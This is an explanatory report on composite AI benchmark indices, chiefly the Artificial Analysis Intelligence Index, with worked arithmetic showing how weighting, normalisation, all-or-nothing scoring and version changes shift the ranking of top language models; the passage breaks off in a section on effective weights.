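# Composite AI benchmark indices: how weighting, saturation and version changes move the ranking of the top models

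## What a composite index of AI benchmarks is

A composite index of AI benchmarks is a single number that a publisher calculates from an AI model's results on several tests. The publisher uses the same formula for every model and ranks the models by this number. AI companies cite their place in these rankings when they release a model, journalists use them to report who is ahead, and buyers use them to shortlist models.

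One widely used example is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models and the services that host them. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on version 5.0.1 of the index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). Each score is an average over nine quite different tests, and Artificial Analysis chose the tests, the scale and each test's share of the total. A score of 65 therefore does not mean that Claude Fable 5.2 solved 65% of any particular set of tasks.

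### Benchmarks, harnesses and effort settings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. HLE-Diamond, for example, has 1,000 very hard exam questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. A second language model checks each answer against the official one, and the score is the share of correct answers. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add the condition that a community of researchers adopts the dataset and metric as a shared way to compare methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) extends that definition to tests with a human in the loop. According to the paper, developers want to use benchmarks to compare models, track a model's progress and find its weak spots. A benchmark becomes a component of an index when the index includes its score.

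Many newer benchmarks have no exam-style answer key. In FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, a model has to change a real open-source project, and its grade depends on whether the project's maintainer would merge the change. The model has to read files, run commands, check the output and try again, but a language model by itself only produces text. Software called the harness carries out the commands and feeds the results back to the model. The harness also sets limits, such as how many turns the model gets before it must submit its work.

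Artificial Analysis runs all models in the same harness on a given benchmark of its Intelligence Index. On FrontierCode 2.0, it uses Stirrup, its own open-source harness, with a cap of 500 turns. Its separate Coding Agent Index instead scores each model inside a named product. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 67 in OpenAI's Codex, about level with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. These scores measure a model and a harness together and don't show how much each contributed.

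A model's effort setting, such as low, high or max, determines how much reasoning it may do on each task. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched v5.0 of its index on 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, at a cost of $0.98 per task, and 58 at max, at $10.04 per task. It led the runner-up, GPT-6 Astra, by one point, with both at max. Each entry in the ranking is therefore a model at a particular effort setting, and a headline that omits the setting usually refers to the most expensive one.

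### Why anyone wants a single number

Composite indices exist mostly because different models lead on different benchmarks. At the launch of v5.0, six models held first place on at least one of the nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 led three and GPT-6 Astra two, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder Full led one each. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (67%) but finished 12 points behind the leader overall. A composite index provides a rule for weighing a win on one test against a loss on another, which is necessary for judging which model is best "in general".

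*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons. Each benchmark measures only a narrow part of what a model can do. Benchmarks also saturate quickly, meaning that the best models soon score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. And a benchmark can compare two models only if both have been tested on it, and often they haven't been.

A single number is so convenient that news outlets report even small differences in it. When v4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index came out in January 2026, the top three models scored 50, 49 and 48, and The Decoder reported a "three-way tie" in the headline of *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. Another outlet could have reported the same scores as a win for OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 scored 50, and the scores alone are not enough to decide which headline is right.

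### The weighted average

The simplest composite index is a weighted average. For model *i*, the index is

$$I_i = \sum_j w_j \, s_{ij}$$

where *j* runs over the components, *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the normalised score of model *i* on component *j* (its result after conversion to the common scale of the index, here 0 to 100), and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the nominal weight, the percentage that the publisher assigns to the component. The weights add up to 100%.

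This example uses two invented models and three invented benchmarks. Model A is better at coding, model B is better at science, and they are close on knowledge.

| | Coding | Science | Knowledge | Index with equal weights | Index with coding at 50% | Index with science at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60.0 | **62.5** | 57.5 |
| Model B | 60 | 64 | 58 | **60.7** | 60.5 | **61.5** |

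Model B leads by 0.7 points when the three benchmarks have equal weights. The last two columns use the same model answers but give one benchmark half of the index and the other two 25% each. Model A leads by 2 points when coding gets half, and model B leads by 4 when science does.

The index gap, which is model A's index score minus model B's, equals 10 times the coding weight, minus 14 times the science weight, plus 2 times the knowledge weight. Model A leads whenever the gap is positive. If the knowledge weight stays at 25%, that happens when the coding weight is above about 42%. Raising the coding weight from 41% to 43% would therefore change which model leads, and no fact about the two models determines which of those weights is correct.

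If one model beats another on every component, no set of positive weights will reverse their order. The choice of weights can decide the order of two models only when each beats the other on at least one component. This is normal among the top models, judging by the six different leaders of October 2026.

### History: from GLUE to the Open LLM Leaderboard

AI researchers ranked systems on shared tests long before chatbots. Raji and colleagues trace the practice to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s. GLUE, released in 2018, made multi-benchmark leaderboards familiar in language research. It ranked systems by a plain average of their scores on nine English language understanding tasks. Systems overtook its human baseline in little more than a year, and a harder successor, SuperGLUE, followed in 2019. Stanford University released HELM in 2022, partly in reaction to the use of a single accuracy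 figure. HELM reported results for many scenarios on several measures, including robustness, fairness and calibration, and when it ranked models, it used the share of comparisons each one won. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard from 2023 to 2025. The leaderboard averaged four benchmarks at first and six later. In 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six with harder ones and rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as zero.

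### The three families in use now

Weighted averages are the most transparent kind of composite index, and this report's main example is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Its publisher chooses the benchmarks, sets their weights and runs the models on every benchmark. Anyone with the component scores can recalculate the index using their own weights.

Latent-ability scales replace hand-set weights with a statistical model, which infers one unobserved ability for each AI model from its results on benchmarks of differing difficulty. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index of the research organisation Epoch AI, which needs results on at least four benchmarks per model, not necessarily the same four. Its scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the rest follows. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped this index too, as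 Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Some rankings use comparisons between models instead of a fixed test. On Arena (long known as LMArena, and "widely cited" according to VentureBeat), a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical fit turns the votes into ratings similar to chess Elo ratings, in which only the differences between ratings have meaning. The ratings measure visitors' preferences, which may differ from a buyer's needs.

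An index can combine these families. The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average, but one of its largest components is an Elo rating from head-to-head comparisons that language models judge.

### What is in the Artificial Analysis index, v5.0.1

Version 5.0.1, of November 2026, has four categories with a quarter of the weight each. Artificial Analysis lists these benchmarks, task counts and weights:

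| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Tasks | Runs per task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work (25%) | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce files such as spreadsheets and memos in simulated business projects | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Complete workflows across simulated office software | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
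| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source projects | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out technical jobs through a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research workflows through a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or decline to | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
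| | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level exam questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

The nine benchmarks supply ten components because AA-Omniscience supplies two. Its share of correct answers has a weight of 10%, and its non-hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. The non-hallucination rate rewards a model for declining to answer instead of answering incorrectly.

Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language-model architectures, shows how the category scores are calculated. Within Coding, FrontierCode's 15% of the index and Terminal-Bench's 10% become 60% and 40% of the category score. Under v5.0, the same arithmetic gives Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort a Science score of 59.8, from 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 61% on the physics problems. Science therefore contributes about 15 of the model's 58 index points. Raschka's figures for Mistral Large 4, from 2 November 2026 and also under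 v5.0, are 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. Their average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. The match is not always this close, because Artificial Analysis freezes each model's Briefcase rating for the index while the published rating can keep changing. For a buyer who wants a model for office documents, the Knowledge Work score is more useful than the total.

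The table also shows that individual tasks carry different weights. Forty physics problems account for ten points of the index, so a model that solves one more of them in all five runs gains 0.25 points. One more correct answer on HLE-Diamond adds 0.01 points.

The model works with tools over many steps in components that make up 70% of the index, and simply gives an answer in the other three, GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond. Decisions about harnesses and turn limits therefore affect most of the total score. The suite is also narrower than the name "Intelligence Index" suggests. It consists mainly of text tasks in English, though some include images, and Artificial Analysis tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately.

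With v5.0, Artificial Analysis moved 60% of the index to benchmarks with private test sets or held-out answers. Publishers keep test sets private so that developers cannot train models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting the tasks.

The version number matters as much as the score. The only change from v5.0 to v5.0.1 was that Artificial Analysis regraded all models on the physics benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort scored 58 on 27 October and 59 on 17 November, possibly because of the regrading. The Artificial Analysis website now labels the index v5.0.2, still with nine evaluations.

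The formula requires all ten components to be on the same scale, but the raw results use different scales. When v5.0 launched, the best result on FrontierCode 2.0 was 46%, and the best on AA-Briefcase was an Elo rating of 1812.

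## Putting unlike results on one scale

FrontierCode and AA-Briefcase each have a 15% weight in the Artificial Analysis index. If Artificial Analysis used their raw results in the weighted average, FrontierCode's 46% would add 6.9 points and AA-Briefcase's rating of 1812 would add 271.8, so the index would be little more than a ranking by AA-Briefcase. Any publisher that averages results on different scales therefore needs a normalisation rule.

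Most normalisation rules are linear:

$$s = 100 \cdot \frac{x - a}{r}$$

Here *x* is the raw result, *a* is the raw result that counts as zero, and *r* is the width of the range that the publisher stretches over 0 to 100. In a comparison of two models *a* cancels out, and the component contributes

$$100 \cdot w \cdot \frac{x_A - x_B}{r}$$

points to the index gap, with the nominal weight *w* written as a fraction. Halving *r* has the same effect on the gap as doubling the weight. A publisher's table of weights shows *w*, while *r* usually appears only in the methodology notes.

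Some analyses can skip putting results on one scale. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a statistical study of economic benchmarks, analyses Elo ratings alongside pass rates. It can do this because it looks for patterns of correlation, and stretching a scale changes weighted averages but not correlations.

### Pass rates and correction for guessing

A pass rate already runs from 0 to 100, so a publisher can use it without rescaling. The range *r* is then 100, and a ten-point lead on HLE-Diamond, which has a 10% weight, is worth one index point.

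Multiple-choice tests are harder to treat this way, because a model that picks at random among four options gets about 25%. Correction for guessing sets *a* to the chance score and *r* to 100 minus that score. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* gives the example of GPQA, a four-option science test, on which a raw 60% becomes 46.7. Scores below chance become zero. The correction doubles the gaps between scores on a two-option test, but widens them by a third with four options and by only 11% with ten.

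The Open LLM Leaderboard adopted this correction in 2024. The announcement, Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, acknowledged that it amounts to changing the weights, and showed how it can reverse a ranking. Model A gets 0 on an open-answer test and 52 on a two-option test, while model B gets 10 and 40. Model A leads on raw averages, 26 to 25. After the correction, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0, so B leads by 5 to 2. (The announcement has a slip in the last step, but the order is the same.)

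Alina Lozovskaia, one of the leaderboard's maintainers, said in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024) that the method gives more weight to benchmarks on which models score close to random. This is only loosely right, because the method stretches the gap between two models' scores by a factor that depends on the number of answer options and is the same whether both models score near chance or near the top.

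After the correction, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA and the pretrained version scored 19.67. These correspond to raw scores of about 28.7% and 39.8%, so the correction widened the gap from 11 points to almost 15. GPQA also replaced MMLU-Pro as one of the two hardest tests on the list, along with MATH Level 5.

Hugging Face reported that five of the old leaderboard's top ten models kept a relatively stable rank: Qwen2-72B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, Command R+ and Smaug-72B. Qwen2-72B-Instruct led the new list with 43.02, ahead of Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.67. Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks when it introduced the rescaling, so the new ranks don't show how much of the reshuffle came from the rescaling.

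### Min-max scaling and z-scores

Min-max scaling and z-scores both take their scale from the models on the list. Min-max scaling gives the worst model 0 and the best model 100 on every component, even on a test where the two are three points apart. A z-score subtracts the average of all models from a model's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how far models typically lie from that average. Every component then has the same typical spread, so the nominal weights more closely match how much each component separates the models.

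The drawback is that a model's score depends on which other models are being compared. When Artificial Analysis released v4.3 of its index in September 2026, it reported four results on Terminal-Bench 4.0: 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 52.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, 49.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 39.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It used these pass rates unchanged. The other two rows below show the scores that the alternative methods would have produced from the same results.

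| Rule | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gap with all four models | Gap without GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate as it is | 59.1 | 52.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Min-max | 100 | 63.0 | 37.0 | 70.3 |
| z-score | 1.32 | 0.29 | 1.03 | 1.68 |

Dropping GPT-5.6 Sol, the weakest of the four, nearly doubles the gap between the two leaders' min-max scores, though their raw results are unchanged. A publisher that used this scaling and added new models every week would keep changing the old models' scores. Fixed limits avoid this, and Artificial Analysis uses them for its Elo component.

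### From Elo ratings to index points

AA-Briefcase combines judged comparisons and pass/fail checks into one Elo rating, which is its headline result instead of a pass rate. Language models compare pairs of submissions on analysis and presentation, and a statistical fit turns the outcomes into ratings. To include the pass/fail checks, Artificial Analysis converts each tested model's results into simulated head-to-head matches, as its *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) explains.

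In v5.0.1, Artificial Analysis converts the rating to the index scale with this rule:

$$s = \text{clamp}\left(\frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}\right)$$

The clamp turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. A rating of 500 is therefore worth nothing and a rating of 2500 is worth full marks. Under the standard Elo formula, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons:

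$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-100/400}} \approx 0.64$$

A 100-point lead is 5% of the 2000-point range, so at a weight of 15% it becomes 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 index points.

This is a small reward for winning almost two comparisons in three. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard had Claude Sonnet 5.5 in first place with 1811 and Claude Opus 5 in fifteenth with 1653, both at max effort. The whole distance between them is worth about 1.2 index points, although AA-Briefcase is one of the components with the largest weight. A narrower range would raise that figure:

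| Ratings mapped to 0–100 | Index points for a 100-point lead | Index points from first to fifteenth place |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 2500 (the actual rule) | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 1000 to 2000 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1500 to 2000 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The narrowest range would quadruple the influence of AA-Briefcase while leaving its nominal weight at 15%. It would also give a score of zero to every model rated below 1500, including GPT-5.5 at medium effort, whose rating is fixed at 1000 to anchor the scale. The wide range distinguishes between weak models and leaves the leaders almost 700 points of room to improve, but it makes the gaps between top models small. Artificial Analysis says it may change the limits as models improve.

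The right range is hard to determine because there is no natural way to convert a win rate into a pass rate. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced v4.2 on 4 September, it called GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase, about 85 Elo points, substantial. After conversion, that gain added 0.64 points to the index. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which entered the index later that month with a weight of only 10%, the same model's lead of 19.2 percentage points added 1.92.

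Elo ratings are relative, so comparisons with a new model can shift the ratings of existing ones. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes a model's rating when adding it to the index. Otherwise, an old model's index score could change because a competitor released a new model.

Changes in method move ratings too. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gave Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1720 at its release in July 2026, but the model's rating on the December leaderboard was 1653. In between, Artificial Analysis had re-anchored the scale, replaced the judges for the pairwise comparisons and changed the statistical fit. The 67-point Elo difference would change the model's index score by half a point. Freezing ratings prevents this drift, but it also means two models' ratings can come from different dates and different sets of opponents.

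### Partial credit, full credit and zero

Before results are normalised, someone has to decide what counts as success on a task. This decision can change the gaps between models' scores as much as the weights do.

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with ten objectives each. Model C completes eight objectives on every task but breaks a rule on two of them. Model D completes all ten objectives on five tasks and four on each of the others, and breaks no rules.

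| Scoring rule | Model C | Model D | D's lead in index points at 5% weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 80 | 70 | −0.5 |
| Partial credit, but zero for a broken rule | 64 | 70 | +0.3 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 50 | +2.5 |

The nominal weight is 5% in every row. Switching from partial credit to all-or-nothing scoring reverses the order and makes the gap five times as large, so the scoring rule acts as a hidden weight.

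Two publishers score AutomationBench, the test of office workflows, by different rules. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives credit only if every check passes, and labels partial credit as a diagnostic. Artificial Analysis divides the checks into objectives, which the model has to achieve, and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the model must not break. In its version, AutomationBench-AA, a task earns the share of objectives completed, or zero if the model breaks any guardrail. Guardrails earn no credit, so a model can't collect points for them by doing nothing.

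When AutomationBench-AA entered the index with v4.3, Artificial Analysis published its results in two ways. On the AutomationBench-AA score, GPT-6 Astra had 68.5%, Grok 4.6 had 66.7% and GLM-5.3 had 62.2%. On the share of workflows completed in full without a violation, GPT-6 Astra had 41.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 had 32.1% and Claude Opus 5 had 28.3%. GPT-6 Astra led the next model named by 1.8 points on the score and 9.5 points on completed workflows. At the benchmark's 5% weight, those leads equal 0.09 and 0.48 index points. If each list gives the top three, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 were ahead of both Claude models on the score but behind them on completed workflows.

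The zeroing rule greatly lowers even the best models' scores. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 73% of objectives but scored 48.6%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). On Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* leaderboard in late November, Gemini 4 Neon at its xhigh setting completed 94% of objectives and scored 79.3%. Three entries tied at 94% of objectives, so the leaders now differ mostly in whether they break rules. Rule-breaking seems sensible to measure for a company that would let the model write to its customer database.

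Strict scoring rules make weak models hard to tell apart. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, April 2026) reported that the best models scored below 10%, which leaves little room to separate the rest. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open 35-billion-parameter model, gives AutomationBench results with and without partial credit because the strict pass rate misses most of the change from one training checkpoint to the next.

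GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, counts an answer only if it meets every criterion for the task, and tasks average about 13 criteria (1,275 over 100 tasks). In one example from Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of 11 criteria on a question about a genetic disorder but scored zero because it listed a related syndrome as a separate subtype.

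A simple model shows what this does to gaps. If an answer meets each criterion with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *k* of them with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*. With *k* at 12.75, the average for GDP.pdf:

| Criteria met | Answers that meet all criteria |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 26% |
| 95% | 52% |

A ten-point increase in the share of criteria met barely changes the score at the bottom of the range, while a five-point increase near the top doubles it. Real criteria are not independent, and tasks have different numbers of them, but the general pattern should hold. In September 2026, under v4.2, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. In the simple model, those scores correspond to meeting 91.7% and 90.0% of criteria, so a difference of less than two points in criteria met produces a seven-point difference in score.

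*GDP.pdf* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, also defines the average share of criteria met, but it ranks models by the strict rate. Ranking by the strict rate on AA-Briefcase would have put the leading models' scores close together. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on that benchmark's individual checks but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis.

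Three components that make up 30% of the weight in v5.0.1 use all-or-nothing scoring. They are GDP.pdf and the two Terminal-Bench components, in which a task counts only if every test passes. AutomationBench-AA and FrontierCode 2.0, which make up another 20%, give partial credit, but an attempt with a single serious fault scores zero.

### Splitting AA-Omniscience in two

Artificial Analysis splits the 15% weight for AA-Omniscience between accuracy, the share of correct answers, which gets 10%, and the non-hallucination rate, which gets 5%. The non-hallucination rate is one minus the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals.

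Suppose model E gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong and declines 10. Its accuracy is 50% and its non-hallucination rate is 20%, so it scores 5.0 + 1.0 = 6.0 index points. Model F gets 45 right, gets 11 wrong and declines 44. Its accuracy is 45% and its non-hallucination rate is 80%, so it scores 4.5 + 4.0 = 8.5. If accuracy carried the full 15% weight, model E would lead by 7.5 to 6.75.

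A model that declined every question would get the full five points for non-hallucination, as many as another model gets for 50% accuracy. The penalty for answering wrongly instead of declining also grows with accuracy, because the denominator includes only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Replacing one wrong answer in every hundred questions with a refusal adds 0.1 index points for a model that answers half the questions correctly and 0.5 for one that answers 90% correctly.

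### Arithmetic and geometric means

Once every component is on the same scale, the publisher still has to choose how to average them. The weighted average is an arithmetic mean, in which ten extra points on one component make up for ten missing points on another with the same weight. The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead:

$$G_i = \prod_j s_{ij}^{\,w_j}$$

If a model scores 60 on each of two equally weighted components, its arithmetic and geometric means are both 60. If it scores 90 and 30, the arithmetic mean is still 60 but the geometric mean is 52. With a geometric mean, a zero on any component makes the whole index zero.

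Raschka's four category scores for Mistral Large 4 under v5.0 have an arithmetic mean of 26.05 and a geometric mean of 23.7. The choice of mean would also change how much an improvement in each category raises the overall score. One more point in any category adds 0.25 to the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean would rise by about 0.46 for a point in Science, the model's weakest category, and about 0.15 for a point in Knowledge Work, its strongest.

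Computer scientists debated how to combine benchmark results long before language models. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, Philip Fleming and John Wallace (1986) examined the practice of dividing a computer's run times by those of a reference machine and averaging the ratios. If machine X runs two programs in 10 and 40 seconds, and machine Y takes 20 seconds for each, Y's ratios with X as the reference are 2 and 0.5. These average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. With Y as the reference, X's ratios are 0.5 and 2, so X looks 25% slower. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases, and Fleming and Wallace recommended using it for normalised results.

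Their argument only partly carries over to AI indices. In a geometric mean, the width of the Elo range would no longer affect the order of models within it, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ratios between them. The lower limit of the range would matter instead. The first-placed model on the December AA-Briefcase leaderboard scores 14% more than the fifteenth with a lower limit of 500, and 24% more with a lower limit of 1000. Unlike a pass rate, an Elo rating has no real zero, so the publisher's choice of lower limit would determine those ratios.

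In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean for its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Under the arithmetic mean, high income could offset poor schooling point for point. A country with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on the three dimensions would get 0.70 with the arithmetic mean and 0.62 with the geometric mean.

Whether an AI index should penalize uneven scores depends on how people use the models. A company that can send its coding work to one model and its document work to another loses little from a model's weak side, so the arithmetic mean, which has no such penalty, is the more natural choice. A penalty makes more sense when a single agent has to research a question, write the code and present the result, because a failure at any step can spoil the whole job.

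## How weights turn score differences into index gaps

An index that uses the arithmetic mean is easy to take apart. Subtracting model B's score from model A's gives

$$I_A - I_B = \sum_j w_j s_{Aj} - \sum_j w_j s_{Bj} = \sum_j w_j \,(s_{Aj} - s_{Bj})$$

so each component contributes its nominal weight times the difference between the two models' normalised scores. A component on which both models score the same contributes nothing, whatever its weight. Positive and negative contributions cancel, so two models with quite different strengths can end up with the same index score.

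When Artificial Analysis launched v5.0 of its index on 27 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra by 46% to 42% on FrontierCode 2.0 and lost to it by 59% to 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Both benchmarks have a 15% weight, so an index of only these two would give both models 52.5, although Opus 5.5 is better at changing software projects and Astra is better at scientific workflows.

The ratio of two components' nominal weights determines how many points on one make up for a point lost on the other. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) interpret weights this way in *Ratings and rankings*, a statistical study of university league tables and country indices. In v5.0, a model that loses one point on FrontierCode (15%) must gain three points on AutomationBench-AA (5%) to keep its index score.

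### Claude Opus 5.5 against GPT-6 Astra

Opus 5.5 led Astra 58 to 57 when v5.0 launched. The first four rows of the table use launch scores. The other rows combine results from different dates, and some give only a limit.

| Component | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Index points for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 42 | +0.6 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 63 | −0.6 |
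| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 64 | +0.4 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 61 | 72 (high effort) | −1.1 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 64.8 (Elo 1796) | at most 57.7 (Elo 1653) | at least +1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | at most 64.1 | 59.1 | at most +0.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | at most 78 | 68.5 | at most +0.5 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | at most 33 | 31 | at most +0.1 |
| AA-Omniscience (two components) | 15% | ? | ? | ? |

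The first four rows add up to −0.7. Opus 5.5 still finished one point ahead, so its net lead from the other six components must be about 1.7 points. This figure is approximate because Artificial Analysis rounds the scores it announces. The true gap between a 58 and a 57 could be anything from just above 0 to just below 2, and rounding in the component scores could shift the −0.7 by up to half a point.

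Astra scored 72% on the physics problems at high effort, while its index score of 57 was measured at max effort. Artificial Analysis named 72% as the best result of any model, so Astra presumably did no better at max effort. For each point that its max-effort score falls below 72, Opus 5.5's deficit would shrink by 0.1.

The limits in the lower rows come from leaderboards. Astra is not in the top fifteen on Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase leaderboard of early December, where the fifteenth entry is rated 1653. Opus 5.5 therefore leads Astra by at least 143 Elo points. The index uses ratings frozen earlier, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating moved by only one point between October and December, so this probably makes little difference. Opus 5.5 is not in the top three in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* results, so it scored at most the third-placed model's 64.1%. The limits for AutomationBench-AA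 and GDP.pdf are the best scores of any model at the launch. Astra's scores on the last three benchmarks date from September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed the model under v4.3.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf together can't account for more than about 1.1 of the missing 1.7 points, so at least 0.6 must have come from AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience together. AA-Briefcase alone seems to account for 1.1 or more, about as much as Opus 5.5's whole lead.

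AA-Omniscience is harder to fill in because the index scores accuracy and non-hallucination separately instead of using the net score, which is correct answers minus wrong answers per hundred questions. Opus 5.5 had the best net score at the launch, 48. A model with 50 right and 2 wrong would have that net score, and so would a model with 70 right and 22 wrong, but the first would get 9.8 index points and the second 8.3. That 1.5-point difference is larger than the gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra on the index.

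The one-point gap is the net result of larger differences in both directions. The first five rows contain at least 2.1 points in Opus 5.5's favour and 1.7 in Astra's. All of Astra's 1.7 points come from Science, where its category score would be 66.6 (using the high-effort physics result) against 59.8 for Opus 5.5. For a research group choosing a model for scientific work, that seven-point difference matters more than the order of the two models in the index.

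### Nominal weight and effective influence

How much a component contributes to a gap depends on the models compared. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 at the launch, 12 points behind Opus 5.5, and the same components contribute very different amounts to that gap.

| Component | Weight | Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra, in index points | Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
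| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | −0.6 | +3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | +0.6 | at least +2.7 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | at least +1.1 | +0.9 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | +0.4 | +3.1 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | −1.1 | +1.6 |

AA-Briefcase has a larger weight than HLE-Diamond but contributes less than a third as much to the lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the nominal weights alone don't explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind.

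A lower weight can also go with a larger effect when one model improves on another. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra cut the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience to 51%, from 92% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. With the v5.0 weights, that improvement is worth 41 × 5% = 2.05 index points, about three times as much as Astra's gain on AA-Briefcase, although AA-Briefcase has three times the weight. (The hallucination rates come from an older set of questions, so this is an illustration and not a reconstruction of Astra's v5.0 score.)

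The AA-Briefcase gain was itself a net figure. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the pass/fail checks and on analysis, but worse on presentation. Gains and losses can offset each other within a component before the index weights apply.

The leading models differ very little on GDP.pdf, one of the index's components. In November 2026 the top three entries on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for it scored 33.4%, 32.8% and 32.8%. That 0.6-point difference is worth 0.03 index points, and tripling the benchmark's weight would raise that to 0.09. Spread also shrinks when scores approach a test's ceiling, but these scores are far below 100%.

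For two given models, weight times difference is the whole answer. Describing a component's influence across many models takes a measure of spread, and it also has to allow for correlation between components. One such measure, which Paruolo and colleagues trace to psychometric work by Stanley and Wang in 1968, is the effective weight:

$$e_j = \frac{w_j \,\mathrm{cov}(s_j, I)}{\mathrm{var}(I)}$$

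The numerator is large if the component has a high nominal weight, models' scores on it are far apart, and those scores rise and fall with the index. The effective weights of all components add up to 1.

Suppose component X of an index has a weight of 15% and a standard deviation of 2 points across models, component Y has a weight of 5% and a standard deviation of 12 points, and the rest of the index has a weight of 80% and a standard deviation of 3 points.

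| | Nominal weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Effective weight, no correlation | Effective weight if X correlates 0.9 with the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 15% | 2 | 0.3 | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Y | 5% | 12 | 0.6 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Remainder | 80% | 3 | 2.4 | 92.8% | 85.4% |

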